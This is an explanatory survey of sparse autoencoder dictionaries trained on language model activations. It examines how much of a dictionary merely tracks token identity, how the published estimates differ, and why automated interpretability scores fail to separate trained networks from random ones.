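# Separating semantic features from token structure in learned dictionaries of model activations

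## What is a learned dictionary, and what is the token part of an activation?

A learned dictionary is a large set of patterns that researchers extract from the internal activity of a language model, in the hope that each pattern stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a step in an argument. The usual tool for building one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rebuilds the model's activity from a few dictionary entries at a time. Researchers use the entries, which they call features, to trace how a model reaches its outputs and to steer what it does. Many features only indicate which word or word fragment the model has just read, which anyone could find out by looking at the text. This raises the question of whether researchers should define features only after removing the part of the activity that can be predicted from that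 word or from some other shallow property of the text.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word ("bank"), part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. The activation has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the dictionary research still uses, and 4,096 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

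*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the standard account of how a model builds an activation. The activation starts as the sum of a fixed vector for the token and a vector for the position. Each layer then adds to this sum in two steps. First, attention heads combine information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and add the result to the current vector. Then a feed-forward block computes an update from the current vector alone and adds that too.

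So information about the token is present from the start, and the model adds information about context to it. But the model has largely rewritten whatever a deep layer holds about the current token. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) found that in GPT-2, activations before and after the first layer are nearly orthogonal, and the average length of activations grows more than a hundredfold through the network.

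### The sparse autoencoder

A model may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that only a few of them are relevant at any moment. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, built on this idea. If each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a large unknown set, a network that must rebuild activations from few parts has a chance of recovering the set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic network as an encoder and a decoder:

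$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $z$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths, with $n$ usually several times $d$. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature. The network subtracts the offset vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$ before encoding it, and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each feature's threshold. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $b_{\text{pre}}$ plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

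Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$. Cunningham and colleagues hold every direction at length one, because otherwise the network could dodge the penalty with longer directions and smaller strengths. The penalty has a side effect: it shrinks the strengths of features that ought to be active. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and use a top-k rule, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With this rule they trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. In either design only a small set of features accounts for any one token in its context, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the republished account of a 2024 dictionary for Anthropic's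 Claude 3 Sonnet, puts it.

A dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, and neither objective rewards features for being meaningful. Common tokens appear so often that features representing them can help with both. In the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited size could have one feature for every possible activation and reconstruct each with a single active feature, but those features would explain nothing about the activations.

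### How researchers score a dictionary

$L_0$ is the average number of features active at a token position. The top-k rule fixes it at $k$; with a penalty, it depends on $\lambda$. Comparisons between dictionaries mean little unless $L_0$ is similar, since more active features make reconstruction easier.

The fraction of variance explained compares the SAE's error with that of a trivial predictor that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

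$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Some papers report the ratio itself, as normalised error or fraction of variance unexplained. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) instead divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

A high share of variance explained can be misleading because many models produce "massive activations", enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, which can put nearly all the variance along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Massive activations can distort any measured share of variance in the same way, including the share attributed to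 tokens. Leaving out the first position of each text lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so this fix doesn't work for every model.

Added cross-entropy measures damage to the model's predictions. Cross-entropy is the average negative log of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and records how much the cross-entropy rises, either as a plain difference or, in Dooms and Wilhelm's version, as a fraction of the original loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard test suite for SAEs, uses a related figure called loss recovered, which is 0 when the activation is set to all zeros and 1 when it is intact. Gao and colleagues distrust that scale because zeroing the activation does so much damage that almost any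 reconstruction scores well. Their 16-million-feature dictionary scored 98.2% on it, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

Automated interpretability scoring is the one common measure that looks at what features are about. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the pipeline. A language model sees passages on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation. A second model, the scorer, then has to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages from the explanation. There are three usual tasks:

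- Simulation: the scorer predicts the strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.
- Detection: the scorer decides, for each whole passage, whether the feature is active.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

For detection and fuzzing, papers report some form of accuracy or the area under the curve, the chance that the scorer ranks a true case above a false one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports the area under the curve. Paulo and colleagues note that an explanation that names the right tokens but ignores their context can still score well on fuzzing, and tends to score worse on detection.

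The absolute values of these scores are not very reliable. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, took stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, and applied a rule that ignored the explanation and only counted marked tokens. When given the number of marks on the false cases, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen did not show that published rankings of features are wrong, but small gaps between dictionaries are doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran SAEBench's version of the score on one fixed dictionary and found that the smallest reliable difference between two single runs was 0.016. Even so, the score could not distinguish differences between close variants of the same architecture from training noise.

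### Splitting an activation in two

Fix one layer, and collect the activations at every place where a given token $t$ is the current one. Call the activation at the $i$-th such place $x_{t,i}$, and the average of them all $\mu_t$. Then

$$x_{t,i} = \mu_t + c_{t,i}.$$

The average $\mu_t$ is the token part. It is the best guess at the activation, in squared error, based only on the current token. The remainder $c_{t,i}$ is the context part.

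Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, apply the law of total variance to this split. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all activations and $p_t$ the proportion of positions at which the token is $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|x - \mu\|^2 = \sum_t p_t \|\mu_t - \mu\|^2 + \sum_t p_t\, \mathbb{E}_i\|c_{t,i}\|^2.$$

For any data, the total variance exactly equals the variance of the token parts plus the variance of the context parts. Since $x - \mu = (\mu_t - \mu) + c_{t,i}$, squaring it gives the square of each part plus a cross term, $2(\mu_t - \mu)\cdot c_{t,i}$. For any one token, $\mu_t - \mu$ is constant and the context parts average to zero, because $\mu_t$ is the mean of that token's activations, so the cross term also averages to zero.

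A small example uses activations of two numbers, two tokens and two kinds of text, all equally common.

| Token and text | Activation | Token part | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", about money | (5, 3) | (5, 1) | (0, 2) |
| "bank", about rivers | (5, −1) | (5, 1) | (0, −2) |
| "the", about money | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| "the", about rivers | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The overall mean is (3, 0). The four activations lie at squared distances of 13, 5, 4 and 8 from it, an average of 7.5. Each token part lies at a squared distance of 5 from the overall mean. The squared lengths of the context parts are 4, 4, 1 and 1, an average of 2.5. The total variance is therefore 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, and token identity accounts for 5/7.5, or two thirds, of it.

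The second number in each pair tracks the topic, with higher values for money. It also contributes 1 of the 5 units of token variance, because its average is higher for "bank" than for "the". The token part includes all the variance that token identity can predict, even variance that topic could predict just as well. The split also depends on the corpus. If "bank" appeared in three money texts for every river text, its token part would move to (5, 2), and the context part of the river use would grow from (0, −2) to (0, −3), even though the model had not changed.

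Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split about 12 million activations from six small models of the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families into token and context parts. In all six, the context part's share of the variance rises with depth. Two other published figures measure different quantities. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that a static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations, but this is variance within a single word, which the token part by construction cannot explain. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) finds that 79–91% of the variance lies within tokens in 13 of 14 models, but it groups positions by the next token, at the second-to-last layer, where the model is computing its prediction. Grouping by the current token may well give a different share.

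### A ladder of shallow statistics

Token identity is the simplest thing one can compute from a text without understanding it, and short token sequences are the next simplest. Dooms and Wilhelm compared activations in GPT-2 small with those the model produces when given only the last few tokens, and found that three tokens gave an adequate approximation across the network. They compared the vectors by angle, which overstates the similarity. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira show that the mean common to all activations makes up a growing part of their length in deeper layers, so any two activations already point in similar directions. Still, some of what is labeled context in the split comes from just the previous word or two.

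The number of tokens used to predict an activation has no natural limit. In a model that processes text from left to right, the tokens so far completely determine the activation, so a long enough sequence predicts all of it, and subtracting that prediction leaves nothing. Anyone who proposes to remove "what shallow statistics predict" therefore has to say how many tokens count as shallow.

Position is a separate matter from wording. Song and Zhong average activations over many texts at each position and compare the size of these averages with that of the activations, after subtracting the overall mean from both. On web text the ratio is 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, so position may matter a good deal in one model and little in another. (They also speak of a context component. It is the average over a whole passage, and differs from the context part defined above.)

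A token's identity determines its frequency, so subtracting the token part removes the effect of frequency on the average activation. Frequency still affects the spread, with context contributing more to the activations of common words. In the middle layer of BERT, for example, the activations for "once" and "winked" have almost the same mean squared length, 494 and 486, but the token part accounts for only 240 of that for "once" and 405 for the rarer "winked".

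Abrahao uses part of speech as a coarser grouping than token identity, since each category contains many tokens. But part of speech also depends on context, because "bank" and "wait" can each be a noun or a verb. Subtracting the token part would therefore remove only part of a feature for verbs, and whether that makes it a feature of meaning is debatable.

### Testing for meaning

A semantic feature activates on a meaning across different wordings, but not on the same words used in another sense. Without a test, it is too easy to label a feature semantic, because a reader looking for a theme can nearly always find one in the feature's strongest examples.

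Three imaginary features would respond differently to the sentences "The bank raised its rates", "The lender raised its rates" and "We fished from the bank". The first fires on every "bank", so it doesn't separate the word's two meanings, and it doesn't fire on "lender". The second fires on "bank" only in financial text, so it separates the two meanings but still doesn't fire on "lender". The third is semantic because it fires on "lender" and the financial "bank" but not on the river "bank". Features like the second exist in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found separate features for the apostrophes in "don't" and "I'll", which a rule about neighbouring tokens could tell apart.

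These cases do not correspond exactly to the two parts of an activation. The feature for "bank" in financial text is tied to a single word, but it varies from one "bank" to the next, so much of it lies in the context part. The semantic feature fires on words like "lender" that almost always carry the financial sense, so token identity predicts a fair amount of it. Large variance in either part therefore does not prove whether a feature is semantic.

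The word "wait" raises the same problem for research on reasoning, where it often marks the point at which a model abandons one approach and tries another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, contrast "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the word but no backtracking, with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which backtracks without the word. In worked solutions the word and backtracking mostly occur together, so a feature for either would look like a feature for both, and telling them apart requires examples that contain only one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) offers a quicker check, the proportion of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. A high proportion suggests that the feature tracks particular words rather than a meaning, but doesn't prove it, since people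 express some meanings with only a few words.

Wang and colleagues also give a procedure for applying the definition. A feature passes if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts, each from a different document, share a stable concept, and if no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, is enough to explain them. This is probably the most usable test so far, but it is lenient because it checks only contexts where the feature fires, not the wordings it misses. The financial "bank" feature might therefore pass if the judge did not count "the word bank, near words about money" as a surface rule.

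### Three versions of the question

"Should the token part go?" can mean three things, and an argument for one is often no argument for the others.

If removing the token part defines what a feature is, only patterns in the context part would count as features, and an apostrophe detector would not, however reliable it was. But models use such detectors. When Cunningham and colleagues deleted an apostrophe feature, the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict a following "s". A defender of the definition has to explain why something with a specific effect on the output is not a feature of the model, or concede that the definition is about what interests people.

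*Removal as a training method.* Dooms and Wilhelm give the SAE a lookup table with one vector per token and add the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so the dictionary doesn't need features for it. The encoder still receives the whole activation, so features can still depend on the token. Delisle and Tan similarly handle the dominant direction that massive activations create, but they remove it before the encoder and add it back at the end. Either method should be judged by whether it improves the dictionary at the same $L_0$. An improvement would be a good reason to train this way even if every token feature was genuine.

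Researchers can use removal to report results without changing the dictionary. They publish a second number, such as Delisle and Tan's figure for variance outside the dominant direction. For tokens, this number would be the fraction of variance explained within the context part, printed beside the overall figure. Reporting it doesn't require a view about what features are, and calculating it takes little more than one average per token.

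## How many dictionary features only track tokens?

Published estimates of the share of dictionary features that only track tokens range from about 0.1% to more than two thirds. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Features that fire on only one word are rare, but features that a single token can activate without context are very common, and many of those also respond to other things.

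### Counts from GPT-2 small

While browsing Neuronpedia, Dooms and Wilhelm noticed that the vast majority of features seemed to follow tokens rather than context. This led them to examine RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features per layer, in a 2024 workshop paper. They estimate that 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. The two groups overlap, probably because a feature for "the" also helps reconstruct "of the" and "in the".

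Dooms and Wilhelm's basic test gives the model one token at a time, preceded only by the marker that opens every text, and records which features become active. With no other context, any activity must come from the token. In layer 8, about two thirds of the way through the model, 76% of features responded to at least one lone token. They then used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each feature in longer text. Among the features that had responded, the token with the strongest lone response was correct for 39%, and at least one token was correct for 66%. These shares equal roughly 30% and 50% of all features in the layer, on either side of the 35–45% estimate. So a feature's response to a lone token is fairly weak evidence that the feature is about that token.

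A minority of layer 8 features didn't respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens. These were the ones Dooms and Wilhelm found semantically interesting.

They also labelled the first 21 features of layer 8 by hand. Nine followed a single token, such as "Pier" or "told", four followed a small set of tokens, and three followed a set of token pairs. Dooms and Wilhelm conclude that more than half of the 21 are uninteresting, which is true only if some of the sets count as uninteresting too. One set was "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". A feature for these words is partly semantic because it follows a meaning across different wordings, but it would not be fully semantic if it also fired on "addressed" in "an addressed envelope", where the word has a different meaning.

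The lone-token test doesn't show how much context the other features need. To find out, Dooms and Wilhelm took the text that activated a feature most strongly and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on. They recorded the shortest ending that activated the feature at all and the shortest that brought it to 90% of its maximum. They left out features with a maximum strength below 10, since weak activity often means a feature has detected nothing. In their own top-k dictionaries, very short endings activated features at layer 5, while features at layer 10 needed longer ones. When they added their per-token lookup table, fewer features could be activated by the last token alone.

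All of these counts describe a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

### Why tokens take up so much of a dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm base their explanation on how often short sequences recur. An SAE trains on one activation at a time, and each activation depends on all the tokens up to that position. Every added token multiplies the number of possible texts by the size of the vocabulary, so long texts almost never repeat, while short sequences repeat constantly. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm counted about 2,000 short sequences that could be over-represented by more than a million to one. Training minimises the average error, so an SAE gains most by reconstructing these frequent cases well, even if it reconstructs rare ones badly.

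Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation depends on more than frequency. They used 256-token training texts, in which only one token comes straight after the opening marker and every later token has a longer context. For the explanation to hold, activations late in a text must also resemble those of the last few tokens on their own.

They tested this on 38,000 texts by comparing each text's final activation with the activations of all the lone tokens. In more than 20% of cases, the closest match was the text's last token or a variant that differed only in capitals or spaces. This held at every layer they tried, and even in Google's Gemma 2B, where a random guess would almost never be right because the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

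This is better evidence than a high average similarity, which the mean common to all activations can inflate. But even a fairly small token component could identify the right token, so the result doesn't show how much of the activation the token explains. Dooms and Wilhelm also point out that the model predicts text less well from short endings than from the full context.

If the explanation is right, SAEs should reconstruct common tokens best. This holds in layers 5, 8 and 11 of RES-JB, where reconstruction error falls as token frequency rises and common tokens activate fewer features. The same trend is weaker for pairs of tokens. Common tokens may be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, so a stronger test would be to retrain the SAE on data with more even token frequencies.

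*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives another reason, which depends on sparsity rather than frequency. Suppose that reasoning texts always contain a cue such as "wait", which contributes a fixed amount $a$ along one direction $v_1$. The reasoning itself takes a different form in each text, and its contribution is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions:

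$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 = 1.$$

If all the directions are at right angles and the sparsity penalty is $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ only once, while the varying part loses it in every direction, even though its typical entry is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 varying directions, the cue keeps 0.75 of its strength. The varying entries have a typical size of 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25, so only about 0.2% of their squared length survives. The calculation assumes that the variation has no structure, but a real SAE could learn directions for the more common forms of reasoning. Tokens can therefore crowd out the rest in this way, but how often they do has to be measured.

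### Features for a single word

Newer counts cover more models but define token features much more narrowly. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) searches 3.5 million features in five models for those that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants. It reports that these features concentrate in layer 0 and become much rarer with scale. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3.9 million features in six models. It appears to be an expanded version of the same study, and it supplies the details needed to interpret the findings.

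For each feature, they take the 20 tokens that activate it most strongly, with strengths $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$, and compute

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{\text{slots held by the most frequent token}}{20}.$$

For purity, "Bank" and "bank" count as the same token. A feature qualifies if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a complete word. Taken literally, the gap condition excludes a feature that fires equally strongly on every "bank", because $v_1$ and $v_2$ would be equal.

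In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualify. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but they divide the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. Out of all 294,912 features, the share is 0.12%. The count depends heavily on the rule. Dropping the complete-word condition raises it to 4,227, and also setting the gap to 0.2 and the purity to 0.5 raises it to 7,171. That is still only 2.4% of all features, far below Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate for dictionaries from the same set.

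The rule finds only a small fraction of the features that track tokens. Of the 364 features it identifies, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. This concentration is unsurprising because the RES-JB dictionaries read each activation as it enters a layer, so at layer 0 the activation is only the token's fixed vector plus the position vector. Every feature there can therefore depend only on the token and its position, yet just 1.35% of them qualify. The others must respond to fragments, sets of tokens or positions, or never fire.

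The concentration is also specific to GPT-2. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues count 82 features in layer 0 and 157 in layer 2. They used a different detector for this model, which flags features whose direction is much closer to one token's fixed vector than to any other's. It accepts at most the top 1% of features in each layer, or about 164, so no layer could have stood out by much. The same cap probably explains why the detector flags between 0.92% and 0.99% of features in each of six SAEs of different designs at layer 12 of this model.

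Cho and colleagues also found that in layer 0 of GPT-2, 66.5% of the single-word features belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% to the 1,000 most common. Per 1,000 tokens, there are about 19 features in the most common band, 24 in the middle band and 2 among the remaining 40,000 or so. Rare tokens are thus around ten times less likely to have their own feature, which is roughly what Dooms and Wilhelm's frequency explanation predicts. Cho and colleagues describe their result as a preference for words of middling frequency, which seems to conflict with that explanation, but the middle band has more features than the most common band mainly because it contains nine times as many tokens.

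Evidence from deleting single-token features indicates that the model uses the information they carry, so they aren't just a by-product of training the SAE. Cho and colleagues deleted these features from the activation at the positions where they were active and measured the change in the model's score for the same token appearing next. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one dictionary, the score fell significantly more than when they deleted other features of similar strength. This measure is narrow, since the current token is seldom the right next one. The size of the effect also depends on the dictionary. In LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Meta's Llama models, the token's rank stayed within twice its previous value 96–98% of the time, probably because other features carry the same information.

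### Larger models and larger dictionaries

The two single-token studies report that these features become rarer as the language model gets larger. In Cho and colleagues' figures, the share falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. But the share rises with the size of the dictionary. For GPT-2 small, it goes from 0.8% to 1.48% as the dictionary grows from 4 to 32 times the length of the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm saw the same pattern with lone tokens. Small dictionaries had no room for features that represent individual tokens, medium ones had features for several tokens at once, and large ones had features for specific tokens.

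Cho and colleagues' comparison changes model size and dictionary size at the same time. The GPT-2 dictionary has 32 features per activation dimension, while the Gemma dictionaries have about 7 and 5. If the width trend from GPT-2 held for Gemma, this difference would lower the share from 1.48% to about 0.8%, which could explain some of the decline but not most of it. Vocabulary size may also matter, because 16,384 features can't include one for each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens.

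The figures are also a little doubtful. Cho and colleagues give 0.50% for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.47% for all its layers together, but one layer's count can't exceed the total if both percentages use the same rule and denominator. They call the trend descriptive because it is based on three models.

The choice of SAE may matter more than the size of the model. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* finds single-token features about 46 times as common in layer 0 of GemmaScope, Google's dictionaries for Gemma, as in LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to their measure, the gap-and-purity rule. LlamaScope's developers trained the SAEs with a top-k rule and then converted them to fixed thresholds, which changed the distribution of strengths so much that the measure detects almost no single-token features. The detector based on directions,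 however, finds 2,872 of them in Llama-3.1-8B.

For very large dictionaries, the best evidence is indirect. Dooms and Wilhelm cite Gao and colleagues' finding that the features of large SAEs fall into two main clusters. The features in the smaller cluster, about a quarter of the total, fire more strongly on select tokens. This suggests that token features are still common in large dictionaries, but are a minority.

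### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

Features that seem to represent something abstract can also depend on tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* compares how features respond to worked reasoning and to general web text. For each model, layer and set of reasoning texts, it selects the 100 features with the largest difference, measured by Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups).

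For each feature, they then found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted three of them into 64-token passages of web text. They also tried inserting pairs and triples of adjacent tokens, and varied the placement. Of the eight methods, they kept the one that had the largest effect on the feature. If the feature tracked reasoning, a few inserted tokens should have made little difference to its activation.

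In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions raised the activity of 45–90% of the features, counting effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2. The effect was large, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, for 23–66% of the features. Keeping only the best of eight methods raises both percentage ranges. Results varied between model families, and in two Gemma-2 models only 1–8% of the features showed a large effect.

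The inserted tokens also appear to reproduce only part of a typical feature's response to real reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, they raised the average strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 seen on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

The features that barely responded were not necessarily semantic either. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write ordinary passages that would activate such a feature, and paraphrase reasoning texts so that the feature no longer fired. They judged that none of the 248 features tested this way tracked reasoning. One responded to sentences of the form "To do this, you first need to do that", whether the subject was image captioning or a walk to some temple ruins. That pattern is shallow, though it doesn't depend on any single token. But the test is very demanding, because Gemini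 had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. Many features that people regard as semantic might fail it too.

In the study, token concentration is the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. It exceeded one half for 30–52% of features on maths problems and 63–78% on a more general set of questions. In Gemma-3-4B, concentration was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones, so a figure from one layer is a poor guide to the whole model.

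These percentages are shares of the features that the researchers chose for distinguishing reasoning texts from other texts, not of a whole dictionary. Reasoning texts have a recognisable vocabulary, so this selection may favour features that respond to characteristic words.

### Comparing the measures

Measuring concentration and inserting tokens can give very different results for the same features. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, on maths problems, only 32% of the features had more than half their activation on 30 tokens, but 90% responded to inserted tokens. Both can be true because a feature may respond to "wait" and also to many other things.

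| Measure | A feature tracks tokens if | Published result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone-token response | it fires on a token without context | 76% in layer 8 of GPT-2 small | includes semantic features that fire on typical words |
| Gap and purity | one whole word dominates its strongest examples | 0.12% of all features in GPT-2 small | leaves out fragments and sets of words |
| Token insertion | a few of its tokens activate it in unrelated text | 45–90% of selected features | counts partial responses |
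| Token concentration | over half its activation falls on 30 tokens | 30–78% of selected features | depends on the texts and ignores context |
| Shortest ending | the last token is enough to activate it | more common in earlier layers | relies on one example per feature |

Of the three imaginary "bank" features from the previous section, one fires on every "bank", one fires on "bank" only in financial text, and the semantic one fires on both "lender" and the financial "bank". The lone-token test would probably flag all three, since "lender" suggests finance even without context. Concentration could also be high for all three, because 30 tokens may cover most of the words for a lender. It would be 1 for the feature that fires on "bank" only in financial text, even though that feature uses context.

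The shortest-ending test could even rank the two features in the wrong order. If the strongest example for the semantic feature ends in "lender", one token is enough to activate it. The feature tied to the financial "bank" might need several more tokens to establish the topic, so it would look more complex. A feature that needs a long ending also isn't necessarily semantic. Dooms and Wilhelm found a feature that fires only when the current token has appeared earlier in the text, which may require a very long context.

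## Do standard quality scores detect token-only features?

Standard quality scores mostly fail to detect token-only features. When researchers train dictionaries on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, the features often score about as well on automated interpretability as those from a trained model. The random network serves as a null model. It lacks what the researchers hope to find, so its scores must have another source, which appears to be mainly features for single tokens.

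### Random networks with high scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each network:

- the trained model
- the model as it stood before any training
- the trained model with all its weights, including the token vectors, replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
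- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs

They drew 100 random features from each SAE and used Llama-3.1-70B to write and score the explanations. Their main score was fuzzing, in which the model uses an explanation to judge whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Single-token features suit this test very well because, if the explanation is "the word 'papers'", the model only has to check whether the marks are on "papers".

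In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model and the three randomised versions scored about the same, while the control stayed near chance. Detection, which is scored on whole passages, gave similar results. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The random networks were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because a random network predicts text very badly whether or not the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

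The fuzzing score also failed to reflect large differences between dictionaries. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only two features per activation dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed activations much worse than their standard SAE, which had 64 features per dimension and 32 active, but its features scored about as well. They compared trained and random networks across several seeds only for the smallest model, so they could have missed modest differences in the larger ones.

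Some explanations of random features sound semantic. In layer 12 of one randomised network, a feature's strongest examples were all on the word "small", and the explanation began "Adjectives describing size". Nothing in those examples suggests that the feature would fire on "large" or "tiny".

### Why the control matters

The randomised networks keep nothing the model learned, except the token vectors in one version, but each token still has one consistent vector. The control keeps the learned weights, but its tokens no longer have consistent vectors. Scores stay high in the randomised networks and drop in the control, so a consistent vector per token can be enough for a high score.

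This makes sense because each activation starts as the token's vector, and a feed-forward block with random weights still turns the same input into the same output. Attention with random weights mixes in earlier tokens without selecting the relevant ones. Activations for "papers" therefore probably stay close to one another through many layers, so an SAE can give them a feature.

However, the control removes more than the identity of the current token. It also changes the vectors of the context tokens at every occurrence, so the network can't identify any of the tokens in the text. The control's low score therefore doesn't show that the trained model's score comes only from the current token. A more precise control would redraw only the current token's vector.

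### Which features earn the high scores

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in an earlier paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained one dictionary on a one-layer model and another on the same model with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled. Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where automated scores did separate trained from random networks, but the results were more mixed.

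Human ratings favoured the trained model. So did a test in which a language model used a feature's explanation to predict which next tokens the feature would promote. The language model was right about 74% of the time for the trained model's features and 50% of the time, the rate for guessing, for the shuffled model's. But the shuffled model's features had the higher median score when the task was to predict where features were active, the kind of score most papers report.

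Bricken and colleagues then separated the single-token features, those whose largest activation fell on the same token in all 20 of their strongest examples. The shuffled model had more of these features than the trained model, and they were trivial to predict because even their weak activations were on that token. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which scored about as badly as individual neurons. A dictionary's average score can therefore rise because more of its features follow single tokens. Reporting scores for the two groups separately would avoid this.

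Using random passages as counterexamples makes the problem worse. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in financial text, and its explanation is "the word 'bank'". Random passages seldom contain the word, so a scorer using this explanation will rarely be wrong. EleutherAI, the research group whose software Heap and colleagues used for scoring, acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether an explanation is precise enough, and has experimented with taking counterexamples from features with similar directions. If one of those features fires on river banks, the explanation should fail on that feature's passages.

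### Measures that separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_v$ be the share of a feature's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $v$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, about 0.69 if two tokens share it equally, and about 3.4 if 30 tokens do.

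In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers covered more tokens. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The average fuzzing score doesn't show this difference. The control had consistently high entropy, but its features had no usable explanation, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful.

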